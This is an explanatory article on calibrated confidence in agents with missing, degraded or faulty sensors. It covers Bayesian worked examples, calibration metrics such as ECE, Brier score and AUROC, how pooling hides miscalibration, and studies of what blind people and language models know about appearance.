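# Calibrated Confidence in Agents with Partial or Faulty Senses

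## What does it mean for an agent with limited or faulty senses to be calibrated?

An agent is anything that forms a picture of the world and acts on it, such as a person, a robot, an autopilot or a language model that calls software tools. It knows the world only through its input channels, which can include eyes, ears, cameras, radar, typed prompts and the output of search tools. Every channel misses some information and sometimes fails, so an agent that has to act anyway needs a measure of how far to trust its best guess. That measure is its confidence, the probability it gives to its answer, whether it states the number in words or an engineer reads it from the agent's internal probabilities.

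An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of the claims it makes with 70% confidence, 70% are true. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains the idea with a weather forecaster. He is well calibrated if, over a very long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gave a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for his other figures. Judging his calibration takes a record of many days, because rain on a single day with a 30% forecast doesn't show that he is poorly calibrated.

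Engineers also speak of calibrating instruments. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines this as a two-step operation. The first step establishes how an instrument's indications relate to values provided by measurement standards, including the uncertainty in both. The second step uses that relation to convert later indications into measurement results. For example, a thermometer that shows 2 degrees Celsius in melting ice reads 2 degrees too high, at least near freezing, and anyone who knows this can subtract 2.

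A calibrated instrument is neither necessary nor sufficient for a calibrated agent. A cheap thermometer that nobody has ever checked may be off by several degrees, but a reader who is 95% sure only that the true temperature lies within ten degrees of the reading may still be right 95% of the time. A reader who trusts a recently checked laboratory thermometer to the hundredth of a degree, when it is accurate only to the tenth, is overconfident. Calibrating an instrument does, however, show how its readings relate to the world, and an agent needs some knowledge of that kind to set its confidence sensibly.

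### Bayes' rule and the obstacle detector

That knowledge is the agent's sensor model: its assumptions about how likely each reading is in each state of the world. A sensor model runs from the world to the reading. The agent needs to go the other way, from the reading it has to the state of the world it cannot see, and Bayes' rule makes the turn. It starts from the prior, the probability the agent gave to a hypothesis before the reading came in, and yields the posterior, the probability it should give afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* entry states the rule in a form that suits a yes-or-no question. For a hypothesis H and a reading E,

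P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / ( P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H) ).

The numerator is the chance that H is true and the reading occurs, and the denominator is the chance that the reading occurs whether or not H is true.

Suppose a robot has an obstacle detector that fires on 90% of occasions with an obstacle and 10% of occasions without one. If an obstacle is present on 10% of occasions, then over 1,000 occasions there are 100 obstacles, and the detector fires for 90 of them. It also fires on 90 of the 900 clear occasions. Half of its 180 firings are therefore genuine, so the posterior probability of an obstacle after a firing is 0.50. The detector stays silent on the other 820 occasions, 10 of which have an obstacle, so the posterior after silence is 10/820, or about 0.012.

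Many people leave out the prior and wrongly expect a probability near 90% after the detector fires, because it is right nine times out of ten. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* has the same structure. A drug test correctly identifies 95% of heroin users and 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use heroin. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has a probability of only 0.227 of being a user. The positive result is strong evidence, since it raises the probability more than sevenfold, but it is still much more likely to be a false positive than a true one.

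The arithmetic is shorter with odds. The prior odds of an obstacle are 1 to 9. The detector is nine times as likely to fire with an obstacle present as without one (90% against 10%), so a firing multiplies the odds by nine, giving 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.50. This factor of nine, the likelihood ratio, is all the detector contributes. In a sequence of readings, the posterior after each reading becomes the prior for the next. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024), a guide for roboticists, describes a robot that estimates its place in a room this way, starting with a rough guess and correcting it as sensor data come in.

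### Missing, degraded and faulty inputs

So far the detector has been noisy but sound, meaning it makes mistakes at the rates the agent expects. Channels also fail in ways that change those rates.

An input is missing when a channel delivers nothing, whether or not the agent notices. An agent that notices has no reading to put into Bayes' rule, so it stays at its prior, which is 0.10 for the robot. A prior can still be informative. Senanayake describes a Mars rover that cannot see the ground behind a boulder. Given the geography, flat ground or a two-metre pit is plausible, but a pit ten kilometres deep is unlikely. If the rover's map marks the hidden area as uncertain, the rover can plan a safe route around that area.

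A degraded input carries less information, but still some. Fog and darkness degrade a camera's input, and tall buildings degrade satellite positioning. Suppose fog leaves the robot's detector firing on 60% of obstacles and 40% of clear scenes. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.5, and a firing now raises the probability of an obstacle only from 0.10 to 0.14. The less reliable the sensor, the less each reading should change the agent's confidence, and if the detector fires equally often with and without an obstacle, its readings should not change that confidence at all.

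A faulty input is difficult to handle because it delivers plausible readings that are wrong. Suppose the detector is stuck "on" at random 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 occasions, it is stuck on 200 and fires on all of them, though only 20 have an obstacle. On the other 800 it works as before, firing for 72 of the 80 obstacles and giving 72 false alarms. That makes 344 firings, 92 of them for real obstacles, so the correct probability of an obstacle after a firing is 92/344, or 0.27. An agent unaware of the fault still gives 0.50.

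A detector that is stuck on is never silent, so every silence comes from a working detector. An obstacle is present in 8 of the 656 silences, a rate of 0.012, which is the same as without the fault. The agent's confidence after a silence is therefore calibrated whether or not it knows the detector can stick.

If a detector goes dead 20% of the time and the agent can't tell a dead detector from a quiet one, missing input looks the same as a reading of "nothing there". The probability of an obstacle after a firing doesn't change, but the correct probability after silence rises to 0.033, nearly three times what an agent unaware of the failures believes.

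| State of the detector | Correct probability of an obstacle after it fires | Correct probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| Degraded (fires on 60% of obstacles, 40% of clear scenes) | 0.14 | 0.069 |
| Stuck "on" 20% of the time | 0.27 | 0.012 |
| Dead 20% of the time, with no sign that it is dead | 0.50 | 0.033 |

An agent that assumes a sound detector gives the figures in the top row whatever the true state is.

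### Known and unknown faults

The stuck detector gives every agent that uses it the same readings, but the agents' sensor models differ in how much of the fault they include.

If a warning light comes on whenever the detector sticks, an agent that can see the light disregards those firings and stays at 0.10, and it gives 0.50 to every other firing. Without the light, an agent that knows the detector sticks 20% of the time can't tell the bad firings from the good ones. But it can work out that 200 of every 344 firings, or 58%, come from a stuck detector, so it gives every firing the weighted average of 0.10 and 0.50, which is 0.27. Both agents are calibrated, but the first agent's forecasts are more useful because they separate cases that the second has to lump together. An agent with neither the light nor the 20% figure gives 0.50 to all 344 firings and is overconfident, since only 92 of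 them are correct.

An agent that knows how its sensory channel fails can correct for the failure, even if it cannot repair the channel or tell which readings are bad. Without that knowledge, it is confidently wrong. For a machine, knowing means that its sensor model gives the fault roughly the right probability, which need not involve anything like awareness.

Robotics has a related distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. Senanayake divides uncertainty into aleatoric, the randomness that more data cannot remove, and epistemic, which comes from a lack of data, and labels them "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". The second label fits loosely, because the rover's ignorance of the ground behind the boulder is epistemic, yet the rover can represent it. A stuck detector that nobody has told the robot about is unknown in a stronger sense, because the robot's model doesn't represent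 it at all.

A theorem of Dawid's suggests that the unaware agent cannot find the error by examining its own beliefs. Dawid considered a forecaster who makes one forecast a day, learns the outcome before making the next, and is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. He proved that any such forecaster, even a bad one, must give probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, mentioned a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of no rain on every even-numbered day. That person is coherent, and so is the robot that trusts a stuck detector, so the robot's expectation of being calibrated is no evidence that it is.

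Whether an agent is actually calibrated depends on whether its model allows for the truth. Dawid showed that if a forecaster spreads his prior over every possibility in a model, and the process that generates the data is among those possibilities, then under mild conditions his forecasts will be calibrated. A robot that leaves the detector's firing rates open allows for the truth, but one that is certain they are 90% and 10% does not, because the stuck detector fires on 92% of obstacles and 28% of clear scenes. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who, after r occurrences in n trials, gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) to an occurrence on the next trial. If the robot applies this rule only to the times the detector fired, then after 344 firings, 92 of them at obstacles, it will put the probability of an obstacle at the next firing at 93/346, or 0.27, even though it has no notion of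 a stuck detector.

The remedy works only if the fault rate stays steady and the robot later learns, through another working input channel, whether an obstacle was there. A real agent may not meet these conditions. For example, a robot that turns back whenever its sensor fires never finds out whether there was an obstacle.

If a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated, then by his own beliefs even a long record of miscalibration gives him no reason to change. Dawid responded that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as the output of someone else's statistical system and revise them when they fail, though he admitted that doing so is incoherent. Kadane objected that Dawid was vague about how long a bad record has to be before it should persuade anyone. Dawid noted that the problem is milder for a constructed system, because people outside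 it can modify or discard it when its predictions go wrong.

An agent should start with a nonzero probability for every failure that could happen. An exercise from a robotics course, the University of Amsterdam's *Probabilistic Robotics PRRO6Y, Fall 2017 Book Assignment 2.8.1* (2017), shows how quickly evidence can raise a small prior. A range sensor measures distances between 0 and 3 metres, and a faulty one always gives less than 1 metre. The robot begins with a 1% probability that its sensor is faulty. A sound sensor gives a short reading a third of the time, so each short reading triples the odds of a fault. After five in a row the probability is 71%, and after nine it is 99.5%. With a prior of zero it would have stayed at zero. The probability rises this fast partly because the exercise assumes that every reading samples a fresh distance. A robot parked half a metre from a wall would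 get nine short readings from a sound sensor.

### What hangs on the difference

Whether a wrong probability does harm depends on the decision it is used for. Senanayake warns that incorrect probabilities can lead to incorrect beliefs about safety. Suppose that for a slow warehouse robot, hitting an obstacle is three times as bad as stopping, so it should stop whenever the probability of an obstacle is above one third. With the stuck detector, a robot unaware of the fault stops at all 344 firings in 1,000 occasions. A robot that knows about the fault puts the probability of an obstacle at 0.27 when the detector fires, and drives on. It hits 92 obstacles, which is as bad as 276 stops and so modestly better than stopping 344 times. If a collision were fifty times as bad as a stop, both robots would stop at every firing.

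With that higher penalty, the dead detector becomes the dangerous one, because the robot should now stop at any probability above 0.02. When the detector is silent, a robot unaware of the fault estimates 0.012 and drives on. The correct probability is 0.033 after silence and 0.50 after a firing. Both are above the limit, so no reading from this detector can justify going ahead. A robot that knows this has reason to consult another sensor, ask for help or hand over to a person. Instructing the unaware robot to hand over whenever the risk passes 2% will not prevent its error after silence, because it checks its own estimate of 0.012 against that limit.

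## How is calibration measured, and what can a good score hide?

Somebody has to compare an agent's confidence with what happened, because the agent cannot find its own miscalibration by examining its beliefs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this takes only two entries per case: the agent's confidence and whether its claim was true. Several scores condense a long record of such entries into one number. Each leaves something out, so an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

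### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups an agent's claims into bins of similar confidence, such as 60% to 70%, and plots the share of true claims in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram for the robot that ignores its sticking obstacle detector has only two points. The point for when the detector is silent lies on the diagonal. The point for when it fires lies well below the diagonal, with a confidence of 0.50 and a share of true claims of 0.27.

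Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical gap in the diagram, with each bin weighted by the number of claims in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|.

The gap for this robot is zero after silence and 0.233 after a firing. Firings make up 34.4% of occasions, so its ECE is 0.344 × 0.233 = 0.080.

The robot uses only two probabilities, so there is no need to choose bins. Most agents use many, so their ECE depends on how the claims are binned. In a wide bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims at 62% confidence, of which 68 are true, and 100 at 68% confidence, of which 62 are true. If all the claims share one bin, the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. If each confidence level has its own bin, the ECE is 0.06.

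Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds so few claims that chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes four claims at 75% confidence, exactly three of them will be true only 42% of the time. ECE averages the absolute sizes of the gaps, so these chance errors don't cancel out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and scored it on 200 examples at a time, using the usual 15 bins of equal width. The measured error was consistently well above zero. Bins that each held the same number of examples gave less biased results.

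The bias can lead engineers to choose the wrong method of correcting a classifier's confidence. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three such methods for each of ten classifiers. The choice agreed with a more careful estimate of the true calibration error for only three of them. Their own version of ECE, which adapts the number of bins to the data, agreed for seven. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes replacing the bins with a classification algorithm that learns how often each forecast comes true, though the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the algorithm fits the data.

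Even with better estimation, an agent can reach a calibration error of exactly zero by always giving its overall success rate as its confidence, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A robot with no sensor that always gives an obstacle a probability of 0.10 can therefore have the same ECE as a robot with a working detector.

### The Brier score and its three parts

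Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the problem with a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, because some procedures guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster, who scores 0, beats the second, who scores 0.25.

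The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out how the score splits into three parts:

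Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. It is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and it depends on the world alone.
- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event follows that forecast. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated forecaster has zero.
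- **Resolution** is the average squared distance between those same frequencies and the base rate. It grows as the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and a constant forecast has none.

For the obstacle detector, the base rate is 0.10, so uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.090. A working detector fires 18% of the time and is silent the other 82%, so its resolution is 0.18 × (0.50 − 0.10)² + 0.82 × (0.012 − 0.10)², or 0.035. This lowers the score to 0.055. The table gives the same calculation for a detector that sticks "on" or goes dead 20% of the time.

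| Robot | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor, always gives 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Working detector | 0 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Sticking detector with a warning light | 0 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Sticking detector, no light, fault allowed for | 0 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Sticking detector, fault ignored | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Detector that goes dead, fault ignored | 0.0004 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.018 |

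The robot that ignores the sticking scores 0.094, slightly worse than a robot with no sensor. Sticking lowers the resolution from 0.035 to 0.015, and adjusting the confidence cannot restore it. Ignoring the fault adds 0.019 of reliability error, which outweighs the detector's remaining benefit. A robot that accounts for the fault rate avoids this error, and a warning light also recovers part of the lost resolution.

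Siegert constructs a forecaster with the same defect. The true chance of an event takes six equally common values from 5% to 55%, and the forecaster gives five of them correctly but announces 100% whenever the chance is 55%. That one exaggeration makes the reliability term (0.034) larger than the resolution (0.029), so always forecasting the average would score better. Some current AI models have a similar problem. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading language models for their confidence, and several got worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser would, despite reasonable accuracy.

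A bad reliability term is easier to fix than poor resolution. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can remove it, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time, by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when it made that forecast. For the robot, this amounts to the counting rule in the previous section, and it needs the same feedback about obstacles.

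Resolution can also mislead when reported alone. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution. That forecaster's reliability term and Brier score are both 1.

The total Brier score can also make a dangerous fault look trivial. Ignoring a detector that goes dead adds only 0.0004 to the robot's score, and the result, 0.063, is still far better than the score with no sensor. Yet if a collision is again counted as fifty times as bad as a stop, the robot does worse than one with no sensor. Over 1,000 occasions it stops 144 times and hits 28 obstacles, which is as bad as 1,544 stops, while a robot with no sensor would stop all 1,000 times and hit nothing.

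*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that a good result on one scoring rule, such as Brier's, cannot guarantee that everyone who acts on the forecasts will do at least as well in the long run as they would by acting on the base rate. Calibrated forecasts do guarantee this, whatever the user stands to gain or lose. But a forecaster who always gives the base rate is also calibrated, so calibration ensures only that trusting the forecasts is no worse than having none.

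### Ranking answers and deciding when to defer

Operators often mainly want to know which of an agent's answers to check. Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the agent's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

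If an agent identifies objects in photographs with 85% accuracy and always reports 85% confidence, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Its operator can't use that confidence to decide when the agent should defer to a person. If the agent defers whenever its confidence is below a threshold, it will never defer with a threshold of 85% or lower, and always defer with a higher one. Confidence values that vary slightly but cluster around the average accuracy cause nearly the same problem, and *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE can stay deceptively low in this case.

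*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports such a case in a small vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. On clean images, the reliability diagram for the model's stated confidence looked much like the one for its internal probabilities, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal probabilities. However, the model got 99 of those 100 images right, so both AUROCs depend on a single wrong answer.

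AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure overconfidence. If we compute it by comparing obstacles with clear occasions instead of correct answers with wrong ones, the working detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the sticking one has 0.82. A robot that allows for the fault and a robot that ignores it both score 0.82, because both give a higher probability of an obstacle after a firing than after silence.

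Ferdous makes AUROC the main measure for decisions about whether to defer, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in deployment than calibration. The better measure depends on how the threshold for deferring is set. An operator who can test different thresholds on cases with known answers only needs scores that rank the cases well. If the threshold is instead calculated from how bad each kind of error is, as with the warehouse robot that should stop above a probability of one third, the probabilities themselves have to be accurate.

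### Coverage of intervals and prediction sets

Instead of making a yes-or-no claim, a robot may report that a wall is between 4.1 and 4.5 metres away, or that the object ahead is either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Coverage is the share of these intervals or sets that contain the truth. Intervals that an agent labels 90% should contain the true value 90% of the time, and lower coverage means the agent is overconfident. Engineers apply a related test to navigation filters, checking whether the actual errors are as large as the filter's stated uncertainty implies.

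Coverage doesn't measure how informative the intervals are. An agent could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving an interval that includes every possible distance nine times out of ten and one that includes only impossible distances the tenth time. Reports should therefore give the average interval width, or set size, alongside coverage. Coverage is also an average over cases, and even methods built to guarantee it, such as standard conformal prediction, guarantee only that average.

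### How pooling hides failures

Suppose the photograph agent works outdoors, always gives 85% confidence, and a third of its pictures show fog. Out of 300 pictures, it gets 190 of the 200 clear ones right (95%) and 65 of the 100 foggy ones (65%), for a total of 255 (85%). Its pooled ECE is zero even though it is underconfident by 10 points in clear weather and overconfident by 20 in fog. The errors cancel because there are twice as many clear pictures as foggy ones.

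They cancel only for this mix of weather. If fog became as common as clear weather, accuracy would fall to 80% and the ECE would rise to 0.05 without any change in the agent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* concludes more generally that calibration depends on both an agent's confidence and the cases it meets.

An agent that noticed the fog and reported 95% confidence in clear weather and 65% in fog would also have a pooled ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.108 instead of 0.128, and its AUROC 0.76 instead of 0.5. It could defer in fog and answer the other two thirds of the pictures with an error rate of 5%. Those scores distinguish the two agents, but someone who has only the 0.128 can't tell that the problem occurs in fog.

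Researchers have found the same cancellation in real systems. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model whose ECE was 0.073 when all 1,065 decisions were pooled, but 0.143 when averaged over separate groups of decisions. The model was underconfident by 0.05 in the largest group and overconfident by 0.22 in another. The small-sample bias that Roelofs and colleagues measured may explain some of the increase, because a group of 25 decisions counted as much as one of nearly 700, but that bias would not produce errors in opposite directions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied language models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

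In these cases the researchers chose the groups beforehand. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead trained a program to find kinds of input on which a model was consistently over- or underconfident. They applied it to 12 language models on four sets of test questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions it found exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average. Pooling therefore hid errors on a large share of ordinary inputs, not just on rare exceptions.

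Pooled coverage has the same defect. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) works through an example with two hospitals and two states of missing data. To reach 90% coverage, one state needs a threshold of 0.80 and the other 0.88. A single pooled threshold of 0.838 gives too much coverage in one state and too little in the other. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports that the group on which its model was most overconfident also had one of the three largest shortfalls in coverage.

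Correcting the pooled figure doesn't solve this. The agent's confidence is always 85%, so a correction based only on that confidence must change it by the same amount for all 300 photographs. Such a correction can also make matters worse. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) constructs a forecaster for which every adjustment that restores overall coverage leaves too much coverage in one regime and too little in the other, and the error is almost as large as possible.

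Calibration reports should therefore give a separate score for each input condition, such as clear weather and fog, or a working, degraded and missing camera. This takes more data. In the hospital example, a comparison between the pooled threshold and separate ones came out wrong or tied in 64.2% of trials with 25 test cases for each combination of hospital and missing data, but in 1.9% with 1,000. A report also can't cover a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, not even pooled ones.

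### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Researchers must also decide what counts as a language model's confidence. They can ask the model for a figure such as "80%", which is called its stated or verbalized confidence. They can also use the probabilities the model computes as it generates text. The model writes in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, so researchers can multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in its answer.

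Token probability and stated confidence measure different things. A token probability is the chance that the model writes particular words at a given point in the text. If a model is confident of a fact but could phrase it in five ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. Stated confidence is about whether the answer is true, but the model generates it as text and may write a figure it often uses. Users and other programs usually see only the text, so they depend on the stated figure.

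Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a probability.

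Changing the prompt also changed how token confidence ranked the answers. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so either measure could look better depending on the prompt. By ECE, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Changing the prompt moved the ECE comparison by 0.287 on average, while changing the method of estimating ECE moved it by at most 0.027, so for these models the choice of bins mattered much less than where the researchers read the confidence.

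Stated confidence also had weaknesses. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models' stated confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. Changing a correct answer from another accepted form to the reference form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

A model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated may still have the relevant information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a pattern in models' internal activity tracks their accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the pattern that goes with their stated confidence. Calibration results for one of these measures therefore don't carry over to another, and neither do thresholds for deferring. A threshold of 0.5 on token confidence would reject most answers after the bare question and accept most of the same answers after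 the longer prompt.

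## Can an agent that senses little be right about how much it does not know?

An agent can base its confidence only on what it already knew and what it receives through its input channels. For example, a robot that sorts tomatoes with a greyscale camera gets the same image from a ripe red tomato and an unripe green one of the same size, shape and brightness. The likelihood ratio between "ripe" and "unripe" is therefore 1, so the image doesn't change the robot's odds.

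Later processing cannot bring the difference back. The output of any program that the robot runs on an image depends only on that image, plus perhaps some random numbers. For any output,

P(output given ripe) = sum over images of P(output given image) × P(image given ripe).

If ripe and unripe tomatoes produce each greyscale image equally often, output computed from those images can't distinguish them. Neither a bigger neural network nor a second greyscale photograph would help. Engineers call a feature of the world unobservable when no sequence of an agent's readings can reveal it.

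The robot can still beat chance if ripeness is correlated with something its camera records. Suppose half the tomatoes are ripe and half are large, and 70% of the large ones are ripe but only 30% of the small ones. A robot that knows these figures can judge ripeness from size. It has to get them from another source, such as a person who sees colour, because its own camera never shows which tomatoes are ripe.

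### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth have never seen a colour, but they hear sighted people talk about colours all their lives. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. The study compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and used 35 more sighted people online as a reference group for some tasks. In the main task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each pair of animals landed in the same pile and correlated the results between people and groups.

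| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour, even though colour was easier to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in one or two words and largely agreed on them, while their labels for shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known more about colour than shape.

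Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. Colour is harder to infer, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The mistakes fit this account. When asked whose shape was the odd one out among a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. In one case, inference was more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said they have skin.

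In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) offered another explanation for the poor results on colour: the way sighted people talk doesn't help anyone learn the typical colours of animals. People tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) note that this leads some smaller language models to call bananas green.

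The two explanations are compatible, and Hauptman's own experiment shows that blind people do well on colour when they can reason about it. Nineteen blind and 59 sighted adults estimated how many colours 60 man-made objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. The average blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, against 0.72 for the average sighted participant. In both groups, the estimates closely followed separate ratings of how much having many colours helps an object's function (0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones). People can work out without seeing a fairy-tale book that it is colourful, because its maker wants to attract children. Blind people are less likely to know colours that they can't work out this way. In earlier work that Hauptman and colleagues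 cite, every sighted participant called bananas yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

Brain imaging suggests that the two routes to colour knowledge are partly separate. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) found one region, in the left anterior temporal lobe, that supports knowledge of object colours in both blind and sighted people, and other regions that do so only in sighted people. Sighted people seem to need both kinds of region. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 33 stroke patients. Patients with more damage to the nerve fibres between that temporal region and the visual cortex had a weaker trace of colour knowledge in the visual cortex and did worse on tests of object colour.

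These findings do not establish whether blind people know how much they are missing. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how familiar each animal was on a scale from 1 to 4, and blind participants gave lower ratings than sighted participants (2.58 on average, against 3.26). People with less information should give lower ratings, but the researchers caution that the two groups may have used the scale differently. Hauptman's team collected confidence ratings but did not report them.

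### What language models recover from text

A model trained only on text is a more extreme case, since it cannot use touch or hearing instead. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 dimensions and compared the ratings with those of several thousand people. Seven dimensions measure qualities that are not tied to a particular sense, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, such as smell or touch, and five concern actions with a given part of the body.

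For each dimension, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Training, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
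| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the human level on any sensory or motor dimension. Images seem to help, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

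It isn't certain which models count as blind. Hauptman and colleagues also gave their colour task to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as trained on images. The model's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of the average participant, blind or sighted. If that version was trained on images, the correlation doesn't show what text alone can provide. The model's explanation of its estimate for an instruction manual began "Most I've seen". If the model had never received an image, the explanation referred to visual evidence it didn't have.

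All four models are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and did not restrict the choice to models trained on text. The models freely listed properties of abstract nouns such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion and word association, then compared the mix for each word with the mix people gave. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models did no better.

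When the same models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, the best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did do better. So the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do unless asked. Qiu (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language without any contact with the world.

### Why a narrow channel doesn't prevent calibration

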